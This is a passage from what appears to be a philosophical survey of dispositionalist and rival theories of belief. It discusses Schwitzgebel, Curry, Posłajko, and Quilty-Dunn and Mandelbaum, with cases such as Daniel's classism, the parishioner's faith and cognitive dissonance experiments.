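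Schwitzgebel counts it as an advantage that his account allows for both intuitions and predicts when people will have each. Standard externalists have to say the two men's beliefs always differ and then explain why the co-workers seem right to treat them as the same, but the explanation isn't hard to find. The co-workers care only about whether Dwayne will do the work as well as Wayne did, and "exactly the same opinions" may be a loose way of saying he will. Schwitzgebel also relies on his own sense of what is natural to say about the engineers, which other people may not share.

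### Sincere judgement or the whole profile

People often ask what someone believes for no special purpose, and philosophers want a standard for belief in general. According to *intellectualism*, sincerely endorsing a claim on reflection is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. The alternative standard also requires the believer to generally act and react as if the claim were true. In his earlier work, Schwitzgebel argued mainly that the alternative makes better psychological sense of cases such as people who endorse racial equality but act otherwise. In a later chapter, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2021), he defends it on practical grounds.

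Schwitzgebel's 2017 draft of the chapter describes Daniel, a thirty-year-old philosophy graduate student. Daniel sincerely says that low-wage workers deserve at least as much respect as well-paid professionals, argues passionately about it with his right-leaning uncle Jordan, and makes a point of tipping generously. But when he tries to be nice to low-paid workers, he is often condescending. He corners a man clearing tables at a diner and tells him that his work is just as valuable as writing philosophy. He listens more respectfully to people who look successful. On a plane, he might briefly feel that something was wrong if a man who looked like a migrant labourer had extra legroom while a well-dressed engineer was squashed into a middle seat. These tendencies are stable, and he can show several at once, as when he disrespectfully lectures a housekeeper about the evils of classism.

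Schwitzgebel calls cases like Daniel's "antecedently open", meaning that more than one classification is reasonable given the facts. Whether a fetus is a person is another such case. He thinks that how we classify such cases expresses what we think is important, and that we should therefore choose with our values in mind.

He argues that philosophers should reserve their most important words for the most important things those words could plausibly mean. By his count, 13,480 abstracts in the *Philosopher's Index* from 2000 through 2016 used some form of "belief" or "believe", about twice as many as used "judgment" and related words. He also argues that how people generally act and react matters more than what they would endorse on reflection, so "belief" should refer to the general pattern and "judgment" to the endorsement. On this usage, Daniel judges that the working poor deserve equal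 respect but doesn't fully believe it.

Schwitzgebel supports this with three claims about the effects of the choice. If philosophers said that Daniel believes in equal respect because he feels sincere when he says so, they would imply that he already has what matters most, and that how he treats people is secondary. They would also narrow their own subject, since most of those who made belief central to the philosophy of mind were trying to understand thought and action in general. Finally, intellectualism makes it too easy for Daniel to think well of himself, because he can find out what he believes just by asking himself what he would endorse. On the whole-profile standard, he would also have to consider whom he interrupts and whose approval he wants. Schwitzgebel thinks his argument could work without one or even two of these claims, and he acknowledges that they depend on values and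 guesses that not everyone will share.

The choice makes little difference to most everyday beliefs, because people who say that there is a mug on the desk usually act as if there is one. It matters mainly for beliefs that people care about having, such as the belief that women and men are equally intelligent. It can also matter in mathematics, where someone might agree, on reflection, that a line segment contains as many points as the whole of space, yet regularly reason as if this were false. An intellectualist could say that she believes it, while on the whole-profile standard she would be somewhere between believing and not believing it, or would lack the belief.

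### The intellectualist's reply

Intellectualists can also appeal to practical considerations. When people ask someone what he believes, they normally want to know what he thinks on reflection. If Daniel answered "kind of" when asked whether the working poor deserve equal respect, he would probably give the wrong impression. Schwitzgebel accepts this drawback of his proposal. He says that in ordinary life people use belief attributions both to report what someone would say and to predict or explain what he does. Daniel's grandmother might scold him by asking whether he *really* believes what he says about the poor. At sixty, after years of disappointing jobs under horrid bosses, Daniel himself might say that deep down he didn't believe it at thirty. Ordinary usage therefore doesn't clearly favour either standard.

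Intellectualists can also keep the word "belief" for sincere judgement and urge people to pay more attention to a person's other dispositions. Gendler's notion of alief allows her to do this. Schwitzgebel has no objection in principle, but he guesses that philosophers would change their habits faster if the word "belief" itself drew their attention to conduct. This guess about the sociology of philosophy is a fairly weak reason to prefer one definition to another.

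A better reply is that we need to credit Daniel with the belief in order to criticise him properly. If he believes in equal respect, he is failing to live up to his convictions, but if he only half believes in it, he may find his behaviour less jarring because it partly reflects what he believes. Schwitzgebel doubts that many people would use the whole-profile standard as a reason not to change. He adds that in some cases it would be better if people felt comfortable about the mismatch. Nancy, for example, sincerely says that her underachieving son will soon be one of the top salespeople in his company, but much of her behaviour is more realistic. Schwitzgebel could also say that the critic only needs the notion of "judgement", since we can blame Daniel for treating people in a way that he judges to be wrong.

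Daniel might also become defensive if people told him he didn't really believe what he said. According to Schwitzgebel, some research suggests that it helps to credit people with virtues they don't fully have, and other research suggests that frank confrontation works better. He concludes that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Uncertainty about which approach would do more to improve Daniel's behaviour limits Schwitzgebel's practical case as much as the intellectualist's. The claim that conduct matters more than endorsement doesn't depend on this evidence.

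To be plausible, the whole-profile standard must allow that someone can believe she ought to do something she rarely does. In a comment under his blog post *Against Intellectualism about Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2021), Schwitzgebel explains that a woman who seldom exercises can still believe that she should if enough of her other dispositions fit. Merely saying "I should exercise" is not enough, but she might also feel guilty about not exercising, plan ways to avoid temptation and ask friends to help her.

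Some intellectualists offer a reason that doesn't depend on practical consequences. They argue that beliefs are intelligent states, and that only the states behind speech and conscious judgement are intelligent enough to be beliefs. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, examines two versions of this argument. In Gendler's version, beliefs respond to evidence at once. Marley-Payne answers, as Schwitzgebel does, that sincere statements often don't. Sam, a teenager, would revise what he says about how much work he needs to do to get a good job if his friends told him the job market had changed, but not if his family did. Rich says there is nothing wrong with eating meat, whatever anyone tells him about slaughterhouses, but he would change his mind if he visited one. But some states that people can't put into words respond to evidence very well. Bob, a baseball fielder,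 can't say where a ball will land, but he runs to the right place when he sees it in the air.

Reflection does not always make people more responsive to evidence. Marley-Payne cites a 1999 experiment by Halberstadt and Levine, who asked basketball experts to predict the result of a game. Those who had to give and analyse reasons beforehand were less accurate on the whole than those who didn't.

The other version of the argument, from Stephen Stich, is that beliefs combine in inference. Marley-Payne replies that even things we can easily say don't always combine. Someone who knows how to spell "deny" may be unable to think of a four-letter word that ends in "eny". By contrast, in a rally in the 2006 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer combined what he knew about Rafael Nadal with what he could see of the ball and the court to set up a winning shot, far too quickly for conscious deliberation.

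These examples show that the states behind speech are imperfect in the same ways as the states behind other behaviour, so requiring intelligence doesn't favour intellectualism. Marley-Payne then proposes that any sufficiently sophisticated state that guides action should count as a belief. This would apparently give Daniel two contradictory beliefs about the working poor. Schwitzgebel could accept the examples but reject the proposal, since his view requires only that the facts leave the choice of standard open.

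Another possibility is to let both sides have a kind of belief, as Buckwalter and his colleagues do with thin and thick belief. Schwitzgebel doubts that cases like Daniel's divide so neatly. Daniel's judgements about the poor are not all egalitarian, and his spontaneous reactions are not all biased, because he sometimes connects with a poor person with admiration and respect. Schwitzgebel also worries that if there were two kinds of belief, nobody would know which kind a speaker meant by plain "belief".

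The two standards are closer in practice than they appear in this debate. In his comment under the blog post, Schwitzgebel also says that attributing the belief to Daniel might be "perfectly fine" in a seminar, where people mostly care which claim he is willing to defend. He compares Daniel to a man who is courageous on the battlefield and cowardly elsewhere, whom we can simply call courageous during a battle. In terms of the Spanish example, an intellectualist puts nearly all the weight on affirming a claim. Schwitzgebel accepts that this weighting is sometimes right but objects to making it the default.

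Schwitzgebel agreed with a reader who signed as Gumby Bush that there are several context-sensitive ways of thinking about belief, but he asked what decides which of them we should favour. The reader answered that the context does. People in an ethics seminar, for example, usually want to predict how the others will argue, not what they will eat. Schwitzgebel replied that he was thinking mainly of what people profess and choose in everyday life, as when parents say that their children's happiness matters more than success at school. This reply is reasonable if most people who ask about such beliefs want to know how the parents treat their children, but it gives him no reason to correct someone who has said that she wants to know only what the parents would say.

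### Convenient verdicts

An attributor who can choose the weights can pick ones that flatter him. Daniel could call himself a believer in equal respect by applying the seminar's standard on every occasion. Schwitzgebel complains that intellectualism encourages this, because it lets a man who treats women as stupid and enjoys his friends' failures comfort himself that his attitudes are egalitarian and generous. The opposite standard can be convenient too. After losing an argument, Uncle Jordan could point to what happened in the diner and announce that Daniel doesn't believe anything he says.

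The main check is that weighting a person's dispositions differently does not change them. Once an attributor has a definite purpose, which dispositions bear on it is also largely a matter of fact. Suppose a café owner wants to know whether Daniel would treat her staff with respect if she made him manager. How he talks to people who clear tables matters far more than how he argues with his uncle. If Daniel tells her at the interview that he believes in equal respect, he is giving an answer suited to a debate, knowing that she will use it to predict his behavior at work. The reader of Schwitzgebel's blog suggested that some "virtue signaling" depends on this ambiguity.

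Schwitzgebel's account of belief does not stop an attributor from choosing a convenient purpose. A father could say that he is interested only in what he would sincerely say about his children's happiness, and conclude on that basis that he believes it matters more than their grades. Schwitzgebel would reply that the father ought to care more about how he treats his children, which is a good reply but a moral one. A default of judging belief by the whole dispositional profile would at least require the father to explain why he was using a narrower standard. It would also invite comment from other people, including his children, who may know better than he does how he reacts to a bad report card.

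### When to describe instead

A plain "yes" or "no" works well when all its hearers share a purpose that depends mainly on dispositions that favor the same answer, but badly when their purposes differ or nobody knows how they will use the answer. A school report on the child who has learned about the Pilgrims might go to her parents and to her next history teacher. The report could say "She knows when the Pilgrims landed but not who they were," which is only a little longer than a simple attribution and would mislead neither of them.

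Schwitzgebel says a careful description sets out where a person fits the stereotype and where she doesn't, looks for a recognisable pattern in the mismatch, and indicates which dispositions matter most in the context. A Spanish teacher could say that Ellen will affirm the rule until an exception comes to mind, that she hasn't connected the rule with the exceptions she knows, and that her speech is fine.

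A description can also include conditions. Schwitzgebel's 2012 paper gives the example of Alfred, a regional manager who owes his position partly to Bertie, an older colleague who has since retired in embarrassing circumstances. Alfred would react gratefully if Bertie turned up looking rumpled and insecure, but not if Bertie looked sleek and confident. Schwitzgebel says the correct answer to whether Alfred is grateful is "kind of", but anyone thinking of inviting both men to dinner would learn much more from the details.

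Sometimes a small qualification is enough. If Joe has only modest confidence that there is beer in the fridge, we can say he suspects there is. If Antonio is full of faith in church on Sunday and lapses on Monday, an attributor can say on Sunday that he believes in God today, even though over the week he is in between believing and not believing.

A father who asks one of Ana's neighbours whether Ana believes the footbridge is safe probably wants to know whether to let his own children use it. The neighbour should tell him that Ana says it is safe but takes the road when her son is with her.

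## Whether what someone believes depends on the attributor

Two attributors who know the same facts about someone can reach opposite conclusions about what she believes. In *Interpretivism and norms*, Devin Curry (2020) gives the example of a priest and a deacon at a Catholic church who are discussing how to counsel a parishioner. She asks a lot of impertinent questions, and at bible study she has said that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". She also attends Mass every Sunday, professes her faith during the Apostles' Creed and never misses a parish barbecue. The deacon takes her at her word, so he concludes that she doesn't believe Jesus rose from the dead and wants to bring her to believe it. The priest thinks that thoughtful participation in the life of the Church is the surest sign of belief, so he concludes that she already believes it and wants to strengthen her belief.

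Curry stipulates that the two men agree about how she acts, thinks and feels, so neither has evidence the other lacks. Can both be right?

### One parishioner, two descriptions

On Schwitzgebel's account, the parishioner's state of mind is the same whoever describes it. She has some of the dispositions in the stereotype for believing in the resurrection and seems to lack the rest without an excuse, so he would probably say she is in between believing and not believing it. The best description of her would then depend on what the attributor wanted to know.

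This explains how opposite descriptions can each be useful, but it doesn't quite fit Curry's example, because the two men have the same purpose, which is to counsel her. They differ over which dispositions go with believing in the resurrection. Curry points out that Schwitzgebel, who accepts that people's stereotypes differ, mentions relativism only in a footnote to his 2002 paper and immediately plays it down.

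Semantic contextualists hold that what it takes for a belief report to be true can change with the speaker's context. The usual comparison is with "tall". A coach who says that a six-foot man is not tall and a jockey who says that he is can both speak truly, because they apply different standards to the same height. If "believes" works like this, the priest's "she believes it" and the deacon's "she doesn't" can both be true of the same woman. Schwitzgebel's claim about the best description is weaker, since one description can be more useful than another even if the words always mean the same thing.

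A contextualist can attribute the variation to the verb "believes" or to the whole report, including the words after "that". The engineers on Earth and Twin Earth illustrate the second option. When Wayne's co-workers say that Dwayne has the same opinions about water treatment, they may be applying a loose standard for what counts as the same opinion while using "believes" in its usual sense. The two men in the parish might similarly differ over whether believing "that Jesus rose" requires accepting a bodily resurrection or something less literal. But Curry describes them as differing over signs of faith, which fits variation in the verb better.

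People's verdicts change with the choice of verb, as they did in the Capgras studies. Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, mentions that Evan Westra proposes that people have two concepts of belief, and tend to say "thinks" to predict or explain behaviour and "believes" to signal a social identity or enforce a norm. Curry suspects that almost every attribution does some of both. Either way, differences between two verbs don't establish contextualism about one of them, which would require the same sentence about the same person to be true when one speaker says it and false when another does.

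Others would say that the truth conditions stay fixed and only what is appropriate to say changes. Someone who arrives at two minutes past three can say that she arrived at three, which is strictly false but close enough unless the listener needs to know the exact minute. Sarah Moss connects belief with this kind of loose speech in *Full Belief and Loose Speech* (2019). If the priest is speaking loosely, "she believes it" could be strictly false but close enough for a conversation about who belongs to the congregation.

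People who speak loosely usually correct themselves when asked to be precise. A woman who said that she arrived at three will readily agree that, strictly speaking, it was 3.02. The priest seems unlikely to correct himself, because he has a theory of faith on which difficulties are compatible with belief, and he quotes the Catechism to support it. The co-workers who say that Dwayne's opinions are "exactly the same" as Wayne's are more likely to be speaking loosely, since they would probably concede the chemist's point and add that it makes no difference to the job.

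Loose speech also presupposes a strict standard to depart from. If strictly believing something required matching the stereotype perfectly, hardly anyone would strictly believe anything, and nearly all talk of belief would be loose. A defender of the idea could set the strict standard lower, but would then have to say what it requires in the parishioner's case.

### The believer's own stakes

In these proposals, the context is always the attributor's. Some philosophers instead hold that what a person believes can depend on what she herself stands to lose. Suppose the parishioner learns that she has a year to live and can no longer rely on the resurrection when she plans that year. She has no new evidence about the resurrection, but much more now depends on whether it happened. On this view, she may have believed in it while she was healthy and stopped believing when the stakes rose. Every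 attributor would then have to change his verdict, whatever his own purposes.

In Curry's example, nothing about the parishioner changes, so her stakes can't explain why the two men disagree. A dispositionalist can also accept much of what motivates the view without saying that the belief comes and goes. Someone can have a constant disposition to rely on a claim only when little depends on it. Ana, who uses the footbridge alone but not with her son, may be an example.

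### Belief in relation to a model

Curry himself thinks both men are right, because the parishioner believes in the resurrection relative to the priest but not relative to the deacon. He defends a form of interpretivism, the view that to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it. The full definition, in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* (Curry, 2023), is that to believe is to live in a pattern that fits an actual attributor's model of how someone would tend to act, react, think and feel if she took the world to be a certain way. A stereotype is one kind of model, but attributors also build more detailed models of particular people.

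Earlier interpretivists thought that some norm decides which interpretation is correct. Curry applies three of their theories to the parish:

- For Donald Davidson, the correct interpretation is the one that makes the parishioner most intelligible as a rational agent. If the priest and the deacon really disagree, at least one of them is wrong.
- For Daniel Dennett, it is the one that best predicts what she does. Two interpretations could tie, and then nothing further would decide between them, but he expects this to be extremely rare.
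- For Bruno Mölder, it is the one that competent members of the community would accept if they had the evidence. He doesn't specify whether the community is the congregation, the diocese or everyone who attributes beliefs.

Curry replies that these norms may determine which models people ought to use, but that beliefs depend on the models people actually use. He compares belief with colour. A person and a black bear may see a ripe raspberry as different shades of red, and each sees correctly in relation to its own visual system. If the bear's red stands out better against the leaves, the bear's way of seeing raspberries is more useful, but the person hasn't made a mistake. Similarly, the priest's model may be better for keeping a parish together without being more accurate.

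How often attributors' models differ is an empirical question. Curry cites evidence that culture affects how people learn to think about minds, and that languages vary in how many words they have for mental states. He also cites Shannon Spaulding, who argues that people with different social backgrounds often interpret the same behaviour in different ways. Much of this evidence concerns how people acquire and use ideas about minds, and only some of it bears directly on whether they associate different dispositions with the same belief. When Rose and colleagues told Don's story in 22 countries, most people in nearly every sample gave the same verdict. Curry can accept this, because he thinks teaching, imitation and social pressure keep most people's models alike. He expects the priest and the deacon to agree about most of the other parishioners.

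A dispositionalist might wonder why the definition of belief needs to mention attributors. Curry answers that a list of someone's dispositions doesn't show which of them make up a belief. The parishioner is disposed to attend Mass on Sunday, arch an eyebrow at some of the readings and eat ribs at the barbecue. Something has to group the first two dispositions with belief in the resurrection and leave out the third. One option is to group the dispositions that a single underlying state produces, but then the belief might as well be that state, and the account is no longer superficial. Curry thinks the only other workable option is to group them by attributors' models, and that Schwitzgebel already does this when he defines belief by reference to a stereotype.

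He compares being a believer with being nutritious. A peach would contain the same chemicals if there were no digestive systems, but there would be no reason to call any of them nutrients. The comparison supports his account of how the grouping comes about, but it less clearly shows that beliefs depend on there being any attributors. We can sensibly call a fruit on a lifeless planet nutritious, meaning that it would nourish us.

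### Existing without being real

Krzysztof Posłajko also thinks that belief attributions are often true and that surface-level facts make them true, but in his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) he argues that beliefs are not real. Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, takes the book's key insight to be that a category can exist without being real. Posłajko borrows this idea from the metaphysician David Lewis's distinction between natural and non-natural properties. As Curry summarises Posłajko's definition, a property is real if, to a reasonable degree, the things that have it are objectively similar, it figures in causal explanations, and more fundamental properties explain it.

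In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko compares beliefs with heads of state. There are many heads of state, and diplomats have good reasons to single them out. But some are ceremonial figures and others are near-dictators, and he sees little prospect of discovering anything interesting that is true of them in general. He also contrasts valves, which may have nothing in common beyond what makes them valves, with predators, which apparently share many properties that the definition of "predator" doesn't mention. He thinks people who share a belief are more like valves, but he treats this as an empirical matter on which the evidence could still change.

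In his commentary on the book, Curry argues that beliefs meet Posłajko's own conditions once we consider attributors as well as believers. In his example, Alicja thinks that her friends Jan and Lena believe Poland will qualify for the World Cup. How well she predicts their bets depends on whether she is right, so her success depends on what Jan and Lena are like as well as on what she thinks of them. Accusations of witchcraft had terrible effects too, but since there were no witches, those effects have to be explained by the accusers' own psychology. Curry adds that similarities between beliefs can be relational, like those between poisons. Poisons share no chemical property that makes them poisons, but they all harm living things, and nobody should doubt that they are real.

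Posłajko replies that Curry conflates whether an attribution is true with whether it supports generalisations. Many people are truly described as heads of state, although not much follows from that description. He thinks very little follows from someone's believing something, either. In an example he takes from Crispin Wright, a person who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, or may happily plunge in because she likes cold water. People have odd desires, odd background assumptions and weak wills, and others allow for this. The role of a believer may therefore involve little more than saying that the sea is cold, or nodding when someone else says it.

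The example shows that a belief predicts little on its own, as Chisholm's case of Geronimo and his aunt already did. People who attribute beliefs usually also know something about the believer's desires. Alicja doesn't need a law about everyone who expects Poland to qualify, because she knows that Jan and Lena like to bet and want to win.

Posłajko could answer that betting on what one expects is already part of the stereotype, so Alicja has discovered nothing surprising. But on Schwitzgebel's account, no single disposition is necessary for a belief. It is therefore a contingent fact about people that those who *say* Poland will qualify also tend to bet on it, plan the trip and feel let down when the team loses. The main question is how strongly such dispositions are correlated. Curry admits he has no conclusive proof that beliefs have enough causal influence to count as real, and Posłajko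 thinks anti-realism should be the default until realists have better evidence.

Posłajko also thinks that ordinary people are partly wrong about belief. He thinks they decide whether someone has a belief by looking at the surface, and then infer that an inner state is causing her behaviour. One sign of this, he argues, is that people say someone acted "because" of what she believed. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, replies that this is no evidence, since people also say that a glass broke because it was fragile. Posłajko still finds the causal reading simpler, since it doesn't require "because" to work differently in psychology than elsewhere. The glass example weakens that argument, because it comes from outside psychology and mentions only a disposition.

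Schwitzgebel suspects that the ordinary idea of belief contains conflicting strands, including one that treats beliefs as stored inner causes and another that looks only at the surface. If so, philosophers can make the idea precise in more than one way, and dispositionalism is one of them. He thinks Posłajko's view need not be as anti-realist as Posłajko suggests, and that much of the remaining difference between them comes from Schwitzgebel's greater respect for everyday categories that don't match natural kinds. He counts belief as "real enough". Posłajko grants that his motive for stressing the popular error is somewhat idiosyncratic. He wants to preserve the philosopher Paul Churchland's thought that there is something importantly wrong with how people normally conceive of their mental lives.

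### How attributors can be mistaken

If what someone believes depends on the attributor, it may seem that attributors can't be wrong. Alex Byrne posed this as a dilemma for interpretivists. They can appeal to an ideal interpreter who has little connection with real people, or they can let real people's judgements determine what someone believes, in which case nobody ever misjudges anyone's beliefs.

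In *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, Curry (2021) replies that beliefs depend on an attributor's model, not on her judgement. His example is George, who pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia. She hears him denounce factory farming, sees him refuse meat several times, and concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. Her model of that belief includes giving up burgers even when alone and being sincere about factory farming. George does neither, so Nadia is wrong by her own standard. The priest could be wrong in the same way if the parishioner recited the creed only to please her mother.

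So on Curry's account, an attributor can be mistaken about how well a person fits a model, but the model itself can't be mistaken as long as it is a model of how someone takes the world to be. The deacon is right to say that the parishioner doesn't believe in the resurrection, but if he adopted the priest's model, he would be right to say that she does, even if she hadn't changed. An attributor whose model is eccentric or self-serving can therefore be unhelpful or unfair without being wrong. On Schwitzgebel's account, however, an eccentric attributor can be using the wrong stereotype, because the relevant stereotype is, by default, the one that well-educated peers share.

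The believer's own judgment does not settle what she believes either. Curry thinks the parishioner has a third belief, relative to her own model. She may have introspective evidence that the two men lack, but people are often unaware of their own attitudes, and she can misjudge how well she fits her model, just as Nadia misjudges George.

The other views can explain mistaken attributions more easily. A contextualist can say that Nadia's report is false by the standard of her own context, and a defender of loose speech can say that it isn't even close to the truth. Posłajko also holds that an attribution is false if the person lacks the right dispositions, whether or not beliefs are real.

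### Whether attributors really disagree

The deacon would presumably say "No, she doesn't" to the priest. If contextualism is true, it is hard to see what he would be denying. Two people who say "I'm hungry" and "I'm not hungry" don't contradict each other, because each is talking about himself, and the two men would similarly be using different standards. The deacon should also be willing to say, "What you said is true, but she doesn't believe it", which sounds absurd. A contextualist can reply that they are arguing about which standard to use when they counsel her, as people sometimes argue about who should count as tall. This is plausible, since their choice of standard affects what they will say to her, but it means that they aren't arguing about what she believes, though they seem to be.

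Curry faces the same difficulty and accepts the consequence. He thinks that after a long conversation the priest might understand the deacon's model and agree that, relative to that model, the parishioner doesn't believe. The two men could still argue about which model is better for the parish. If each modelled this particular woman, they might well agree that her attitude is sceptical but reverent, which is close to how Schwitzgebel recommends describing mixed cases. They would still disagree about whether that attitude amounts to belief.

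Curry suggests that some philosophical disputes may also arise because the disputants use different models of belief. Schwitzgebel and Gendler, for example, may classify Juliet differently for this reason. If so, Curry's view implies that both could be right, but neither is likely to welcome this, because each has argued that one classification is better than the other. Schwitzgebel's reasons are openly practical, so he can treat the dispute as being about which classification to adopt, without holding that Juliet has a different belief for each philosopher.

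A defender of loose speech would say that the priest and the deacon contradict each other only if both are speaking strictly. Posłajko doesn't discuss this example, but he holds that the word "belief" has many possible precise meanings, none of which seems objectively best. He could therefore say that nothing about the parishioner favours one man's usage over the other's.

### Creatures that nobody interprets

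On Schwitzgebel's account, a wolf that no one ever sees believes that there are deer beyond the ridge if it has enough of the right dispositions. Contextualism and loose speech concern what attributors say, so neither gives any reason to think that the wolf's beliefs depend on anyone noticing them.

Davidson's view has the harshest consequence, since he held that propositional thought requires communication. Curry's view is milder. He requires an actual attributor who has a model of what it is to believe that there are deer nearby, but nobody has to apply that model to the wolf. Since people do have such models, the wolf can fit one even when no one is observing it.

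Curry says that there would be no beliefs if there were no interpreters. Philosophers sometimes object that our ancestors must have had beliefs before they could evolve the ability to interpret one another. Curry answers that when we imagine these ancestors we use our own models, and relative to those models they may well have had beliefs. If we set our models aside, we can equally well imagine that they had only dispositions, and that some patterns of disposition became beliefs once people began to interpret each other.

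This reply allows that the ancestors had beliefs, but it makes the dependence on interpreters hard to detect. Our models apply to creatures that lived long before us, and they would seem to apply equally well to an imagined world in which nobody ever interprets anyone. Posłajko makes a related complaint about Mölder. Boulders exist whether or not anyone interprets them, and Posłajko can't tell whether Mölder thinks beliefs differ from boulders in what they are or are only harder to identify. A dispositionalist can accept that they are only harder to identify. Curry clearly means the stronger claim, that they differ in what they are. But he and Schwitzgebel could agree about all the wolf's dispositions and how well it fits our stereotype, and disagree only about whether it would have had beliefs in a world without attributors.

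## The objection that belief is a state behind the behaviour

Curry and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether belief depends on attributors, but both look for it in patterns of action, thought and feeling. A representationalist would say they have described the symptoms of belief but not the cause. A doctor may recognise measles by the fever and the rash, but measles is an infection, and someone can have it before the rash appears. Similarly, Joe's trip to the fridge and his surprise at an empty shelf would be signs that he has stored the information that there is beer in the fridge. On this view, the stored information is the belief, and it explains why the signs usually occur together.

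Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) give a detailed version of the objection in *Against dispositionalism*. They hold that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation, which is built from parts roughly as a sentence is. Someone who believes there is beer and someone who hopes there is beer stand in different relations to the same representation. They think the believing relation is distinguished by a set of laws about how people acquire, store and change beliefs, and that cognitive science has to discover those laws. They call this position psychofunctionalism.

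### What a pattern leaves unexplained

Beliefs cause behaviour, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum doubt that dispositions can. Fragility alone never breaks a glass, because something also has to hit it. Similarly, a disposition to fetch beer needs a mental event to trigger it, such as the activation of a representation.

A dispositionalist might answer that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition, as the structure of the glass underlies its fragility. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask what underlies Joe's disposition. They don't think it can be one kind of brain state, because nobody has found a general match between particular beliefs and particular kinds of neural activity. A list of all the brain states that might underlie it would be too long and varied to support predictions. If the basis is psychological, the obvious candidate is a representation, but then the dispositionalist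 has adopted the rival theory. She could instead deny that beliefs cause anything, but then she would have trouble explaining inference, because someone who reasons from two beliefs to a third holds the third because she holds the other two.

Schwitzgebel takes no position on whether dispositions cause their manifestations. He says that if a vase's fragility causes it to break, then a belief also causes the believer to assert it, and if not, people are wrong to speak of causes in both cases. He would also consider identifying each particular belief with whatever underlies the relevant dispositions in that person at that time. This removes the need for a long list of possible bases, since Joe's belief and his guest's could have different ones. But for the same reason it doesn't supply the general laws that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want.

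Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum next discuss a card-sorting task that Jerome Bruner and his colleagues described in 1956. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs are much faster and more accurate than people told to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the piles are identical. A representationalist can explain the difference by the negations in the second instruction, since a sorter who sees a spade has to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before she can act. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a dispositionalist should expect the two groups to have the same disposition, or else must simply declare that one belief involves sorting slowly.

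A dispositionalist can resist half of this objection. Only one group would describe the task with the word "not", so the two beliefs have different stereotypes, and her account doesn't imply that the groups will perform alike. But she can't explain why the negative sorters are slower without describing how they process the instruction.

The same holds for Pierre, who thinks that "Londres" is pretty and London ugly. A representationalist can say that Pierre has two representations of one city and doesn't know that they refer to the same place. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum complain that a dispositionalist only reports that Pierre reacts differently to the two names. They add that representations, like sentences, can be true or false, but that it is unclear what it would mean for a disposition to be true.

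### Findings from psychology

Much of the evidence in *Against dispositionalism* concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people feel when they encounter something inconsistent with what they believe. In a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, volunteers did a pointless task, turning knobs. The experimenters then asked them to tell people who were waiting that the task was fun, and paid them either $1 or $20 for the lie. Afterwards, those paid $1 said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did.

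If rewards made people like what they were doing, the volunteers paid $20 should have liked the task more than those paid $1. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the result by three beliefs held by the volunteers paid $1: that the task was boring, that they had been paid almost nothing to say it was fun, and that they were good people. Holding all three was uncomfortable. Twenty dollars was enough to justify a lie, but $1 was not, so the volunteers who got $1 escaped the discomfort by coming to believe that the task was fun.

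People do something similar after making a choice. Someone who ranks twelve albums and then chooses either the sixth or the seventh to take home will later rank the chosen album higher and the other lower. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, this happens only when people have forgotten their original ranking, and the effect is larger in people with amnesia, which suggests that the reasoning is unconscious.

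They use dissonance to explain why Geraldine deplores her friend's parenting over lunch. On their account, talk of teenagers and drugs activates both her belief that Adam smokes and her belief that he doesn't. The conflict is unpleasant, and she relieves it by being especially hard on her friend. They object that Schwitzgebel presents her behaviour as familiar without saying why it occurs.

Other findings concern how thoughts combine. People recognise "nurse" as a word faster if they have just read "doctor", which suggests that they store the two concepts in a connected network. In a 2012 study by Carlo Reverberi and his colleagues, participants read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". A "3" that flashed by too quickly for them to notice made them respond faster to "8", but an "8" did not make them respond faster to "3". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind automatically applies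 a rule of inference to thoughts of the right form. They argue that thoughts would need parts for this to work, and they don't see what the parts of a disposition could be.

These results are evidence that people have structured representations, although several of the dissonance studies are more than half a century old, and any doubts about them also apply to the argument. A dispositionalist can accept all this and say that some representational process disposed the volunteers paid $1 to rate the task highly. Schwitzgebel also allows science to modify stereotypes, so a tendency to criticise one's friends could become part of the stereotype of self-deception.

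To rule out this answer, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum need the further premise, which they state openly, that in any area science studies, we should take things to be whatever figures in the successful explanations. If representations explain the generalisations about belief, then beliefs are representations. They apply the same principle to personality. If psychologists discovered the mental structures that cause conscientious behaviour, conscientiousness would turn out to be those structures. Someone who thinks a conscientious person is just one who pays her bills, keeps her promises and so on will reject the principle for both traits and beliefs.

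### Mixed cases as divided storage

Schwitzgebel has argued that representationalists can't adequately describe people like Juliet and Geraldine, because a representation is either in the "belief box" or not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the metaphor was meant to show that believing and desiring can involve the same representation in different roles, not to describe storage. They think that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict each other. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the railway ran east–west and that the two were parallel. He could hold all three beliefs as long as he didn't consider them together.

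On this view, Juliet has an egalitarian belief in one fragment and a racist belief in another. She uses the egalitarian one when she speaks and plans, and the racist one influences her quick, unreflective behaviour. Geraldine believes both that Adam smokes and that he doesn't, even while she is working on a client's account. The man who is forgetting a name may still have it stored but have trouble accessing it. Access comes in degrees, since a memory may be available to more or fewer mental processes, and with more or less effort. Psychologists can test whether the name is lost or just hard to access by comparing what he recalls unaided with what he recognises on a list.

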